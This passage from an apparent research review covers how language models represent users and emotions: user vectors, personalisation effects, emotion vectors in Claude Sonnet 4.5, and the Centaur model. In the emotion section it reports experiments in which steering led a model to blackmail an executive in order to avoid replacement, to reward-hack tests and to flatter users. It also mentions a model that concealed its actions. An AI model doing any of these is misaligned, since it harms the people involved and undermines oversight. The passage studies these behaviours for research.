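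The method uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and changes neither. The teacher reads conversation $c$. At one layer, the researchers take its activations at the last token, a list $h_T$ of 4,096 numbers, and compress them with a read map $A$ into a user vector of 128 numbers:

$$v=A\,h_T(c).$$

The student never sees the conversation. It receives only a question about the user, and a write map $B$ adds the user vector to its activations at the same layer:

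$$\tilde h_S=h_S+B\,v.$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that the student answers as the original model did with the conversation in front of it. If $b_a(c)$ is the original distribution of answers about attribute $a$, and $\hat b_a(c)$ is the student's, the loss is the average KL divergence between them:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{c,a}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c)\big)\big].$$

Suppose that after one conversation the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to low, middle and high income. A student that assigns each answer a probability of one third has a loss of 0.275 nats. If the user vector shifts the student's probabilities to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the loss falls to 0.028 nats. The student can improve in this way only if the 128 numbers contain information about the conversation.

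Holmov and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and about 31,000 from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

To test reading, they trained linear probes to predict the model's most likely answer about each attribute. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which averages F1 over all possible answers so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading because Llama's answer about education was "university" for 94% of conversations.

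To test editing, they steered the models with the user vectors. For instance, to change a user's inferred gender from male to female, they added the difference between the two answers' average vectors through $B$ and repeated the gender question. They did this for 86 pairs of answers, with 50 conversations per pair. The table compares the user vector with the model's raw activations, which need no write map, and with random vectors.

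| Model | Macro-F1, user vector | Macro-F1, raw activations | Answers flipped, user vector | Answers flipped, raw activations | Answers flipped, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector is 32 times smaller than the raw activations, yet its macro-F1 is at most four points lower. Edits through it also change far more answers. Replacing the write map with a random one, while keeping everything else the same, made the edits work less well for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

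The comparison with raw activations gives the user vector an advantage, though, because the write map was trained to change answers to these same questions, while the raw directions were untrained. The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute changed answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average, a higher rate than raw steering achieved on its target attribute.

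The leakage may occur because the 128 numbers summarise the conversation and the student infers the user's traits from that summary. If the vector conveyed that the user had asked about cheap hostels, the student could infer that she is young and has a low income. An edit that replaced hostels with golf resorts would then change both answers. *CoSToM* raised the same difficulty with activations copied into a second model. One could test this explanation by asking the student what the conversation was about. If it could answer those questions as accurately as questions about the user, the vector would be more a summary of the text than a model of a person.

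Holmov and colleagues give a few examples of edits that changed details in free-form replies, such as the protagonist of a story or the film recommended. These examples are more persuasive than the multiple-choice results because the training never rewarded such changes.

### Stated facts and natural conversations

Researchers can study user models more easily by telling the model something about the user than by collecting conversations from which the model has to infer it. Holmov and colleagues tested whether the two methods give the same result. They wrote four sentences for each value of each attribute, such as "I don't have much money", placed them before 100 unrelated requests, and trained probes on the activations. The probes scored between 0.98 and 0.99 in macro-F1 on requests withheld from training, but only between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34.

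The researchers take this as a sign that stated facts and natural conversation can produce quite different representations of the user. But the test with withheld requests used the same four sentences as the training, so a probe could get a nearly perfect score by recognising the sentence. Such a probe would fail on natural conversations, which lack those sentences, even if the model represented the user the same way in both cases. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what the probes learned than about how the model represents users.

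Probes transferred better in the other direction, from natural conversations to stated facts. Those that read the raw activations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the stated facts, so something in the activations carries over from one kind of evidence to the other. The stated facts are also a rare case in which the right answer does not come from the model. When a user has said that she has little money, the probe has to recover that fact after training only on the model's guesses about other people.

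### Four attributes, one direction

The 13 attributes are less distinct inside the models than their names suggest. Holmov and colleagues compared the directions for four of the edits: from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical of AI to trusting it, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. The mean cosine similarity between them was 0.91, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in 128 dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0.

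Holmov and colleagues conclude that the models arrange all four attributes along a single axis, something like a general judgement of whether the user is friendly. The intent a model infers also affects whether it refuses a harmful request. If scepticism and hostility share an axis, models might treat someone who merely distrusts chatbots like someone who wants to misuse them.

The choice of data may also have produced the axis, because more than half of the conversations were jailbreak prompts. If the models tend to describe their writers as adversarial, sceptical, intolerant of errors and hostile, then each of the four directions mostly reflects the difference between a jailbreak prompt and an ordinary chat. Repeating the comparison on WildChat alone would show how much of the overlap remains. Either way, separate probes for each attribute can succeed even if the model doesn't represent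 each attribute separately, so a list of decodable attributes may overstate how many distinctions a model makes about its users.

### Do different models agree about users?

Holmov and colleagues also compared the user vectors of the three models. In each model, the vectors for different conversations were very similar to their average, which amounts to a default user. The probes decoded this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but only "benign" with high confidence. CKA ignores the average and compares how the vectors vary around it. The mean CKA between models was 0.75 (range 0.73 to 0.79). It fell to 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations so that the vectors no longer matched up.

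They then looked at cases where two models had different beliefs about the same user. They rotated one model's user vectors to best fit the other's, using the average vector for each answer as a guide. After this rotation, the second model's probe gave the first model's answer in 53 to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation.

The shuffled comparison is easy to beat, because two models will score well above 0.01 if both respond to the topic of a conversation or can tell a jailbreak prompt from a recipe request. Holmov and colleagues report no CKA for the raw activations, so it isn't clear that the models agree about users any more than they agree about text in general. The transfer result has a similar weakness. There were at most 44 average vectors to line up in 128 dimensions, so a fitted rotation has a good deal of freedom to match two arrangements even when they have little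 in common. A rotation fitted to mismatched answers would be a fairer baseline than a random one. The researchers also tested the rotated vectors only on the second model's probe, and did not inject them into the model and ask it about the user.

The models' training also overlaps in part. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists WildChat and WildJailbreak, the two collections on which Holmov and colleagues compared the models, among the sources of prompts for fine-tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stage of OLMo's training that used 125,000 pairs of answers, in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a small Qwen3 model wrote the rejected one.

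Qwen and Llama are the most similar pair, with a CKA of 0.79. If this direct link explained the agreement, OLMo and Qwen should be the most similar, but their CKA is 0.73, the same as for OLMo and Llama. All three models could still have learned the same stereotypes about who asks which questions from similar web text, in which case they could agree without being right about the user.

The training target makes this problem worse, because the user vector reproduces the answers a model gives when asked about a person. Those answers vary somewhat with the wording of the question. For a typical attribute, between 72 and 78% of rewordings got the most common answer. Emotional state is a particular concern because Li, Zhou and colleagues found weak agreement between language models' labels and writers' own, so three models could agree that a user is calm when she is furious.

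The results also do not show where the user models come from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the stage of training that uses preferred and rejected answers more than doubled how often a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model agreed with users sycophantically. Training after pretraining can therefore greatly change how a model responds to users. Running Belief Self-Distillation on copies of one model saved before and after each training stage would show whether predicting text is enough to produce the user vector, if the earliest copies can answer the questions at all.

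### Effects on ordinary replies

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied film recommendations, which are closer to everyday use than asking a chatbot to classify its user. They prepared pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five films. Only one conversation in each pair contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of celebrating Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap".

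Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while hints associated with white users changed them in none. The researchers measured how much the activations differed within each pair at the layers that contributed most to the effect. Larger differences in activations went with larger changes in the recommendations when hints had a strong effect, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation was usually weak when the recommendations hardly changed.

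Real users give several demographic hints at once. When Yan and colleagues combined two, they could largely reconstruct the difference in activations from the differences each hint produced alone. However, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. Removing the direction for one hint reduced that hint's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. Whether the other hint kept its influence depended on the model and the attribute.

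This is good evidence that the activations affect ordinary replies, but they may represent the topic and not the user. Someone who has mentioned Kwanzaa may get recommendations for films about Black families just because the conversation has touched on Black culture. The evidence lacks a comparison with a user who mentions that her neighbour celebrates Kwanzaa. If the recommendations changed just as much for her, the model would be responding to the topic.

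Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the most capable commercial models, so the evidence about them comes from behaviour. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models a user's name, email address and background, using 280 different identities, then set tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as estimating how likely the model was to solve a hard problem. Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had said it would in an ethical dilemma was 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known people in AI than for ordinary users, and 5.0 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious.

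Some of this comes from recognising individuals, which is almost the opposite of using a representation shared across people. But invented employees of the same organisations caused smaller changes in the same direction, so the models also respond to a type of user. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered stated confidence in 22, significantly in 16. The name with the largest effect differed between models. In a full run on GLM-5.2, it was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and Askell's ranked 45th.

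The models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed depending on the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

### Profiling

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic information about people from their essays alone. A method like Belief Self-Distillation would make such inference easy on a large scale. Once trained, its read map produces a user vector from any conversation, covering political orientation, income and emotional state, without anyone having to question the model. The method requires access to the model's activations, which the company running a chatbot has but its users don't.

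The resulting profile would record the model's guesses, which would often be wrong. The decoder built by Choi and colleagues did better than asking the model directly, but it still misclassified the gender of 39% of the PRISM participants it was tested on. A company that used such output to set prices or screen applicants could harm people because of attributes they don't have. Holmov and colleagues warn against using the vectors for decisions about individuals.

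The same tools could also help users. Yan and colleagues point out that people currently can't see, contest or opt out of the assumptions that shape the replies they get. Choi and colleagues suggest showing users what the model has inferred about them and blocking personalisation based on attributes they did not mean to disclose. Blocking would have to be selective to be useful, because a user who wants a chatbot to ignore her gender may still want it to remember that she is a beginner. The edits Holmov and colleagues tested in Llama are too imprecise to do this.

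## Emotion concepts in a language model and in people

If predicting text produces representations of mental states, emotions are a good place to look for them. Emotions are clearer cases of mental states than most of the user attributes that researchers have looked for in chat models, and they affect how people write from one sentence to the next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by Anthropic, where they work. For each of 171 emotion words, they found a pattern of activity, which they call an emotion vector, and they showed that changing these patterns changes what the model does. They call this "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

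### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote about 205,000 short stories, 12 for each emotion word on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The instructions ruled out the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a nervous character might wipe his palms on his jeans but never say he was nervous.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the feeling should be apparent. If $\bar a_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

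$$v_e=\bar a_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar a_{e'}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. To measure how active a vector is on new text, they projected the model's activations onto it, so each vector works as a linear probe. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

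Because Claude wrote the stories, the vector for "desperate" captures what Claude associates with desperation, which may not match how desperate people behave. The studies of perceived emotion in social media posts and speech suggest the two can differ greatly.

The vectors respond to other people's writing. In large collections of documents and chats, the passages that most strongly activated each vector expressed the matching emotion. The vectors also responded to messages that only implied a feeling, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. Wording could still explain these results, so the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. A probe that relied on emotional vocabulary could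 not detect this difference, because the vocabulary is the same at every dose.

### What steering changed

To test whether the model uses the vectors, the researchers first looked at its preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score tended to rise with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector ($r=0.71$) and fall with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector ($r=-0.74$).

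The researchers then added a vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, a lead that in chess means winning about 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with preference ($r=0.85$). A general disturbance of the model would not produce this pattern of increases and decreases.

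Steering also changed the model's behaviour in tasks that don't ask about feelings. In one task, the model plays a company's email assistant. The emails show that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model must write a program that adds a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can pass the tests only by using a trick that gives wrong answers on other lists, a kind of cheating called reward hacking. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or used the trick.

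| Steering (strength 0.05) | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The reward-hacking column covers one task, but the pattern was similar across seven tasks. The "desperate" vector raised the average rate of reward hacking from about 5% to 70% over the full range of steering strengths.

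Pleasantness alone doesn't explain these effects, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model agree more readily with users' implausible claims. For example, one user believed that her paintings predicted disasters, and the model told her she had a gift when it was steered towards "loving".

These results are good evidence that the model shares emotion representations across tasks. The researchers derived the vectors from stories about fictional characters, and the same vectors changed both the model's choices between activities and its decisions about computer code.

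### Whose emotion is it?

Someone who has just been fired may be furious, while a good reply to her is calm. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the tone of the reply. The vectors' activity at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply ($r=0.11$). Activity at the colon predicted activity during the reply much better ($r=0.87$) than activity at the end of the user's message did ($r=0.59$). The model therefore uses the same vectors for both speakers at different points in the text.

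However, activity during the user's message doesn't always reflect the user's feelings. In another Tylenol prompt, the user feels great, has no more pain and asks for help getting more pills. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers while the model processed this message, even though nobody in it is terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues think the activity reflects the model's assessment of the situation.

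The vectors also represent the emotions of people the user mentions. The researchers wrote 16 passages that give two people different emotions and then refer to both again. At a later word that refers to one of them, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was inactive in early layers but active in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve each person's emotion when it becomes relevant, much as Llama retrieves what Bob or Carla knows in the stories about the cup and the bottle. However, the 16 passages state each emotion outright, so the model only has to find the right word.

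The researchers then looked for a representation of emotion that stays active throughout a conversation, as a person's sadness may persist while she talks about the weather. They generated dialogues in which characters express an emotion, hide it or talk about something unrelated, and trained a linear probe to pick the character's emotion from 15 options. Chance accuracy is about 7%. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39% of the time when the character didn't express the emotion and the topic was neutral, and between 71% and 83% of the time in the other four conditions. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little apparent emotional content, and the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. This negative result covers only linear probes, and the model could still use its attention mechanism to recover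 a character's emotion from earlier text.

Another experiment shows how the model can represent two speakers' emotions at once. The researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random. For each speaker's emotions, they derived one set of vectors from the person's turns and another from the assistant's turns. The vector for the person's anger while the person speaks was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks. The vectors for the listener's emotion also resembled each other, whether the listener was the person or the assistant. But the vectors for the speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the listener's.

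If Ann is angry and Ben is calm, then while Ann speaks, the model represents her anger along a "present speaker" direction and Ben's calm along an "other speaker" direction. When Ben replies, the model represents his calm along the present-speaker direction and Ann's anger along the other-speaker direction. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the person and the assistant with generic characters. Emotions were also arranged similarly in both sets of directions. For example, fear was close to anxiety in each.

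This is clearer evidence that representations are shared across people than the results from transformers trained on pairs of automata. Claude uses the same representations for whoever is speaking and distinguishes people by their role in the conversation. But the dialogues had only two speakers, so the experiment does not show how the model would distinguish between two listeners.

People may treat themselves as more of a special case. According to *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others*, the brain distinguishes more sharply between one's own states than between other people's. In a further experiment, participants also rated pairs of their own states as less similar than pairs of other people's, but whether the states were their own or other people's explained only about 0.2% of the variation in ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable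 special status for the assistant, though they can't rule out a representation that their method missed.

### What comes from pretraining

The researchers explain the vectors with an argument close to the one about Andreas's encyclopedia. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so representing emotions helps a model predict what people write. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant. Developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. By the same reasoning, the model probably also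 represents states such as hunger and tiredness.

To test this account, the researchers measured the same vectors in the base model, which had only been pretrained. The vectors' activity just before the reply was similar in the two versions on neutral questions ($r=0.83$) and less similar on emotionally charged ones ($r=0.67$). Later training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, by similar amounts on both kinds of question.

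This suggests that most of the machinery already exists after pretraining, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers assumed that each vector means the same thing in both versions and did not measure whether the directions had changed. Deriving new vectors from the base model and steering it with them would more directly test whether predicting text is enough.

### Emotions or situations?

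The case of the cheerful user who has taken too much Tylenol raises the possibility that the vectors represent situations instead of anyone's emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, develops this into a general criticism. If the model represents features of a situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching, a search for "desperate" would find a direction that partly tracks a shortage of options, because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering along that direction would work even if the model had no representation of desperation as such. The search would also miss any feature of the situation that has no counterpart among the 171 words. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of their stories' settings may partly confound the vectors.

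Peiris's main evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, also made them less common. Peiris suggests that the "paranoid" and "perfectionist" vectors have the same effect because both put the model in a cautious context. The link between emotions and preferences also looked different in that report. Activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, or how intense an emotion is (0.35 to 0.43), but not consistently with how pleasant it is (−0.14 to 0.22).

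Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" could increase reward hacking without any visible sign of desperation in its writing. Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation was not the cause, but this argument is less convincing because people can be desperate and sound composed. Peiris later cites the same experiment as a case where steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, which is the opposite of what happened.

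Peiris proposes testing the two explanations on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with features found by sparse autoencoders, a method that does not start from a list of emotions, and did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If that activity did not change while features for concealment were active, something outside the emotion vectors would be driving the concealment. That would matter for safety monitoring, but holding the situation constant and varying the person would reveal more about mental states. For example, a story could have two characters receive the same eviction notice when one of them has been hoping for an excuse to move. If the model represents emotions, it should represent relief for that character and fear for the other, even though the story names neither feeling.

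### The dimensions people use

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to see how the emotions are arranged. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and corresponded to valence, running from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly matched arousal. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along the first direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

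Psychologists have looked for similar dimensions in the brain. *Neural evidence that three dimensions organize mental state representation* (Tamir, Thornton and colleagues, 2015) started from existing theories about how people distinguish mental states. According to Thornton's *Pop summary* of the study, online participants rated 166 states, including planning and exhaustion as well as emotions, on 16 dimensions from those theories. The researchers reduced the 16 dimensions to four that did not overlap: valence, rationality (as opposed to emotionality), social impact (how intense and how social a state is) and "human mind" (how uniquely human and purely mental it is).

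Other participants then saw 60 of the states, 16 times each, in a brain scanner. On each trial they read a word such as "embarrassment" and chose which of two situations, such as forgetting someone's name or snorting while laughing, would cause more of it in another person. The researchers compared the brain's response to each state with its response to every other, in regions sensitive to other people's mental states. If the brain represents states by their valence, two pleasant states should produce similar responses. Valence, rationality and social impact all predicted which responses were similar, but "human mind" did not. Together, the three accounted for about 47% of the variation in the underlying neural representation, after corrections for noise and for a known underestimate in the method.

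A 2020 follow-up combined four sets of scans from more than 113 people and considered 58 possible dimensions. A model built on the same three dimensions still gave the best explanation, accounting for 80% of the variation that was reliable across studies. A different brain study, *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, found dimensions of social desirability and affect, and suggests that social desirability may correspond to social impact.

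Claude's emotion concepts only partly match people's. Valence appears in both, and social impact in people overlaps with arousal in Claude because both include intensity. Rationality has no obvious counterpart among Claude's two main directions. One likely reason is that the researchers gave Claude a list of emotion words, which leaves out states like planning that would mark the rational end of the scale. The comparison with the brain is also indirect, because Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors with people's ratings rather than with brain scans, which researchers have used for Centaur.

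Situations and mental states are hard to separate in people as well. *Neural representations of situations and mental states are composed of sums of representations of the actions they afford* reports that the brain's response to a mental state resembles the sum of its responses to the actions that go with that state. The brain's response to a situation also resembles a sum of its responses to actions, but not a sum of its responses to the mental states common in that situation. These findings fit the idea that people represent a mental state partly through the behaviour it predicts.

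### Why prediction could produce valence

Mental states also predict other mental states. Thornton and Tamir (2017), in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions*, give the example of tired people becoming frustrated. They asked participants how likely one emotion was to follow another and compared the answers with three datasets in which people had reported their emotions repeatedly in daily life. The ratings matched the real transitions well, and did so again in a further study with 2 million emotion reports from the Experience Project website. Later researchers have used the task to compare individuals, and *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* links poorer predictions to loneliness.

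A small example shows how learning to predict such transitions could lead to a valence dimension. Suppose Ann is always content, excited, sad or afraid. At each step she stays in the same state with probability 0.5, moves to the other state of the same valence with probability 0.3, and moves to each of the remaining two with probability 0.1. With the states in that order, the transition matrix is

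$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0.1&0.1\\0.3&0.5&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.5&0.3\\0.1&0.1&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If Ann is excited now, the second row gives the probabilities for her next state. After three steps, the probabilities are 0.300 for content, 0.308 for excited, and 0.196 each for sad and afraid. An observer can still tell that she is more likely to be in a pleasant state (0.608) than an unpleasant one (0.392), but can hardly tell whether she is content or excited, since those probabilities differ by only 0.008.

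This happens because different patterns fade at different rates. We can write valence as the list $v=(1,1,-1,-1)$, with 1 for the pleasant states and −1 for the unpleasant ones. Multiplying by the matrix gives $Pv=0.6\,v$, so each step leaves 60% of the valence pattern. Arousal is $(-1,1,-1,1)$, because excited and afraid are the intense states. Each step leaves only 20% of the arousal pattern, and of any other pattern that compares states without regard to valence. After three steps, $0.6^3=0.216$ of the valence pattern remains, compared with $0.2^3=0.008$ of the others.

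Suppose a predictor can store only one number about Ann's current state. With no information about that state, its average error in predicting her next state is 1.386 nats, and with full information it is 1.168. Storing valence lowers the error to 1.194, achieving 88% of the possible reduction, while storing arousal lowers it only to 1.366, achieving 9%. Training would therefore favour a predictor that stored valence, even though no one had labelled any states as pleasant.

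The probabilities in this example are invented, and the predictor keeps valence because Ann tends to move between states of the same valence. If she mostly moved between states of the same intensity, it would keep arousal. Nothing in the example would make the predictor keep arousal next, because the remaining patterns all fade equally fast. Real emotions also have regularities that a table of transitions leaves out, such as how their intensity changes over time. In *The structure and correlates of beliefs about mental state intensity dynamics*, 457 people, and then another 1,435, drew these changes for various states. Surprise tends to arise sharply, while tiredness tends to build up slowly.

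As the example suggests, people's predictions become less certain over longer periods. Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) found this trend in *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, which asked 62 people about transitions between 37 emotions over intervals from 15 minutes to four days. But people know more about transitions than they could learn from which emotions are similar. Thornton and Tamir found that neither the similarity between two emotions nor their positions on four dimensions fully explained how accurately people predicted transitions. One reason may be that similarity is the same in both directions, while transitions can differ. For example, tired people may become frustrated more often than frustrated people become tired.

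*Transition Dynamics Shape Mental State Concepts* showed experimentally that observing transitions between mental states can shape people's concepts of those states. Computational modelling suggested that people turn these transitions into concepts by placing the states in a kind of mental space. The experiments don't show that people first learn valence this way, because people also feel pleasure and distress and hear others talk about emotions from infancy.

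### Did the model inherit human concepts?

Claude and people may have similar dimensions because Claude learned them from human writing, which already contains human emotion concepts. Writers choose words such as "sad" and "lonely", use them in similar contexts, and explain what their characters feel and why. A model that learns to predict this text could acquire the concepts without working out that hidden states cause behaviour. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Claude and people both arrived at similar dimensions because both have to predict people.

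The axes also exist in much simpler systems. The 2020 follow-up to the brain study found that valence, rationality and social impact also predict which mental-state words are similar in fastText, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers according to the words around it. Sofroniew and colleagues would expect a simple method like this to find similar structure in their stories, or even in the emotion words alone, and they treat the arrangement of their vectors as a sanity check. The agreement with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything independently. The brain scans aren't independent of language either, because the participants were reading emotion words.

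Some findings are harder to explain by inheritance. English uses the same word, "angry", for the person speaking and the person listening, but Claude represents their anger along different directions. To respond to the Tylenol dose, the model also has to combine a number with knowledge about medicine. These findings suggest that the model does more than store which words go together, but they don't show where its categories came from, since people have written a great deal about both conversations and overdoses.

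The origin of the model's emotion concepts makes no difference for many uses. An inherited concept of desperation can still help predict what a desperate person will do, and children also learn much of their emotional vocabulary from others. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, says it is debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in the model, but describes the analysis as instructive. The origin matters more for the hypothesis that predicting behaviour produces representations of mental states. If the model has only inherited human categories, we have less reason to expect the same success with data that contain no descriptions of feelings, or with mental states that people have not named.

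The neural networks in *Transition Dynamics Shape Mental State Concepts* avoid part of this problem because they learned from sequences of mental states instead of prose. But people had already named those states. A stricter test would train a network only on what people do, such as their choices or movements, so that it had to infer the states.

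## Centaur: a language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur comes close to this test. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the choices people made in psychology experiments. The data mostly record what participants saw and which keys they pressed, not what they thought or felt. But Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so Centaur could have inherited human concepts of mental states before it was trained on the experiments.

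### Ten million choices as text

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text, with one transcript per participant running from the instructions to the last trial. In an experiment on learning categories, for example, the transcript records that the participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R, and learned that the correct category was R. In other experiments, participants choose between gambles, remember items, or pick repeatedly from several options whose rewards they have to discover. Psychologists call this last kind a bandit task, after the slot machine.

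Llama's own parameters stayed fixed. The researchers added a small set of new ones (an adapter), equal to 0.15% of the original number, and adjusted only those in a single pass through the data. They scored the model only on the participants' responses and ignored its predictions for the rest of the text. If $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the responses and $h_i$ is everything in the transcript before response $i$, training minimises

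$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(c_i\mid h_i).$$

The model is trained to predict which key the participant presses after a triangle appears, not whether the triangle will appear. It can use everything in $h_i$, including the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the participant's earlier choices.

### New people, stories and tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before the extra training and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per response in nats, where lower is better. Values in different rows can't be compared because the experiments offer different numbers of possible responses.

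| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A model would get Centaur's error of 0.44 if it gave a probability of about 64% to every choice participants made. The equivalent probability is 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment.

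The new cover story was for the two-step task, which is similar to one that animals performed in the study of tiny recurrent networks. A first choice usually leads to a particular place, where a second choice may bring a reward. In Psych-101 the participants fly spaceships to planets, while in the new version they ride magic carpets. The new task structure was a bandit task with three options. This is a small departure from Psych-101, which includes bandit tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning is a bigger departure, because the researchers deliberately kept such problems out of the training data. Centaur also did well on six further types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

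The comparison slightly favours Centaur over the cognitive models. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everybody, which meant treating all participants as learning equally fast, for instance. Centaur could adjust to each participant based on their earlier choices, which may explain some of its lead. On the three-option task, the cognitive model used parameters fitted to a two-option task. Its error of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 from guessing at random among three options, so Centaur's large lead there mostly reflects how badly the cognitive model transferred.

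A model that predicts each next choice well can still behave strangely when it generates a whole sequence of choices, because small errors build up. The researchers therefore had Centaur complete some experiments alone, feeding its own responses back into the transcript. On a bandit task, it earned about as much as people do (54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, some people plan using what they know about where each choice leads, others mainly repeat whatever brought a reward, and many do both. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same variety.

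In one of the simulated experiments, participants had to predict how a player would act in four economic games, where the player was either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Both the participants and Centaur predicted human players more accurately, with Centaur getting 64% of human choices right and 35% of artificial ones. This result could mean that Centaur represents the motives of human players, or only that it has learned which moves are common among people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look for the motives in Centaur's activations.

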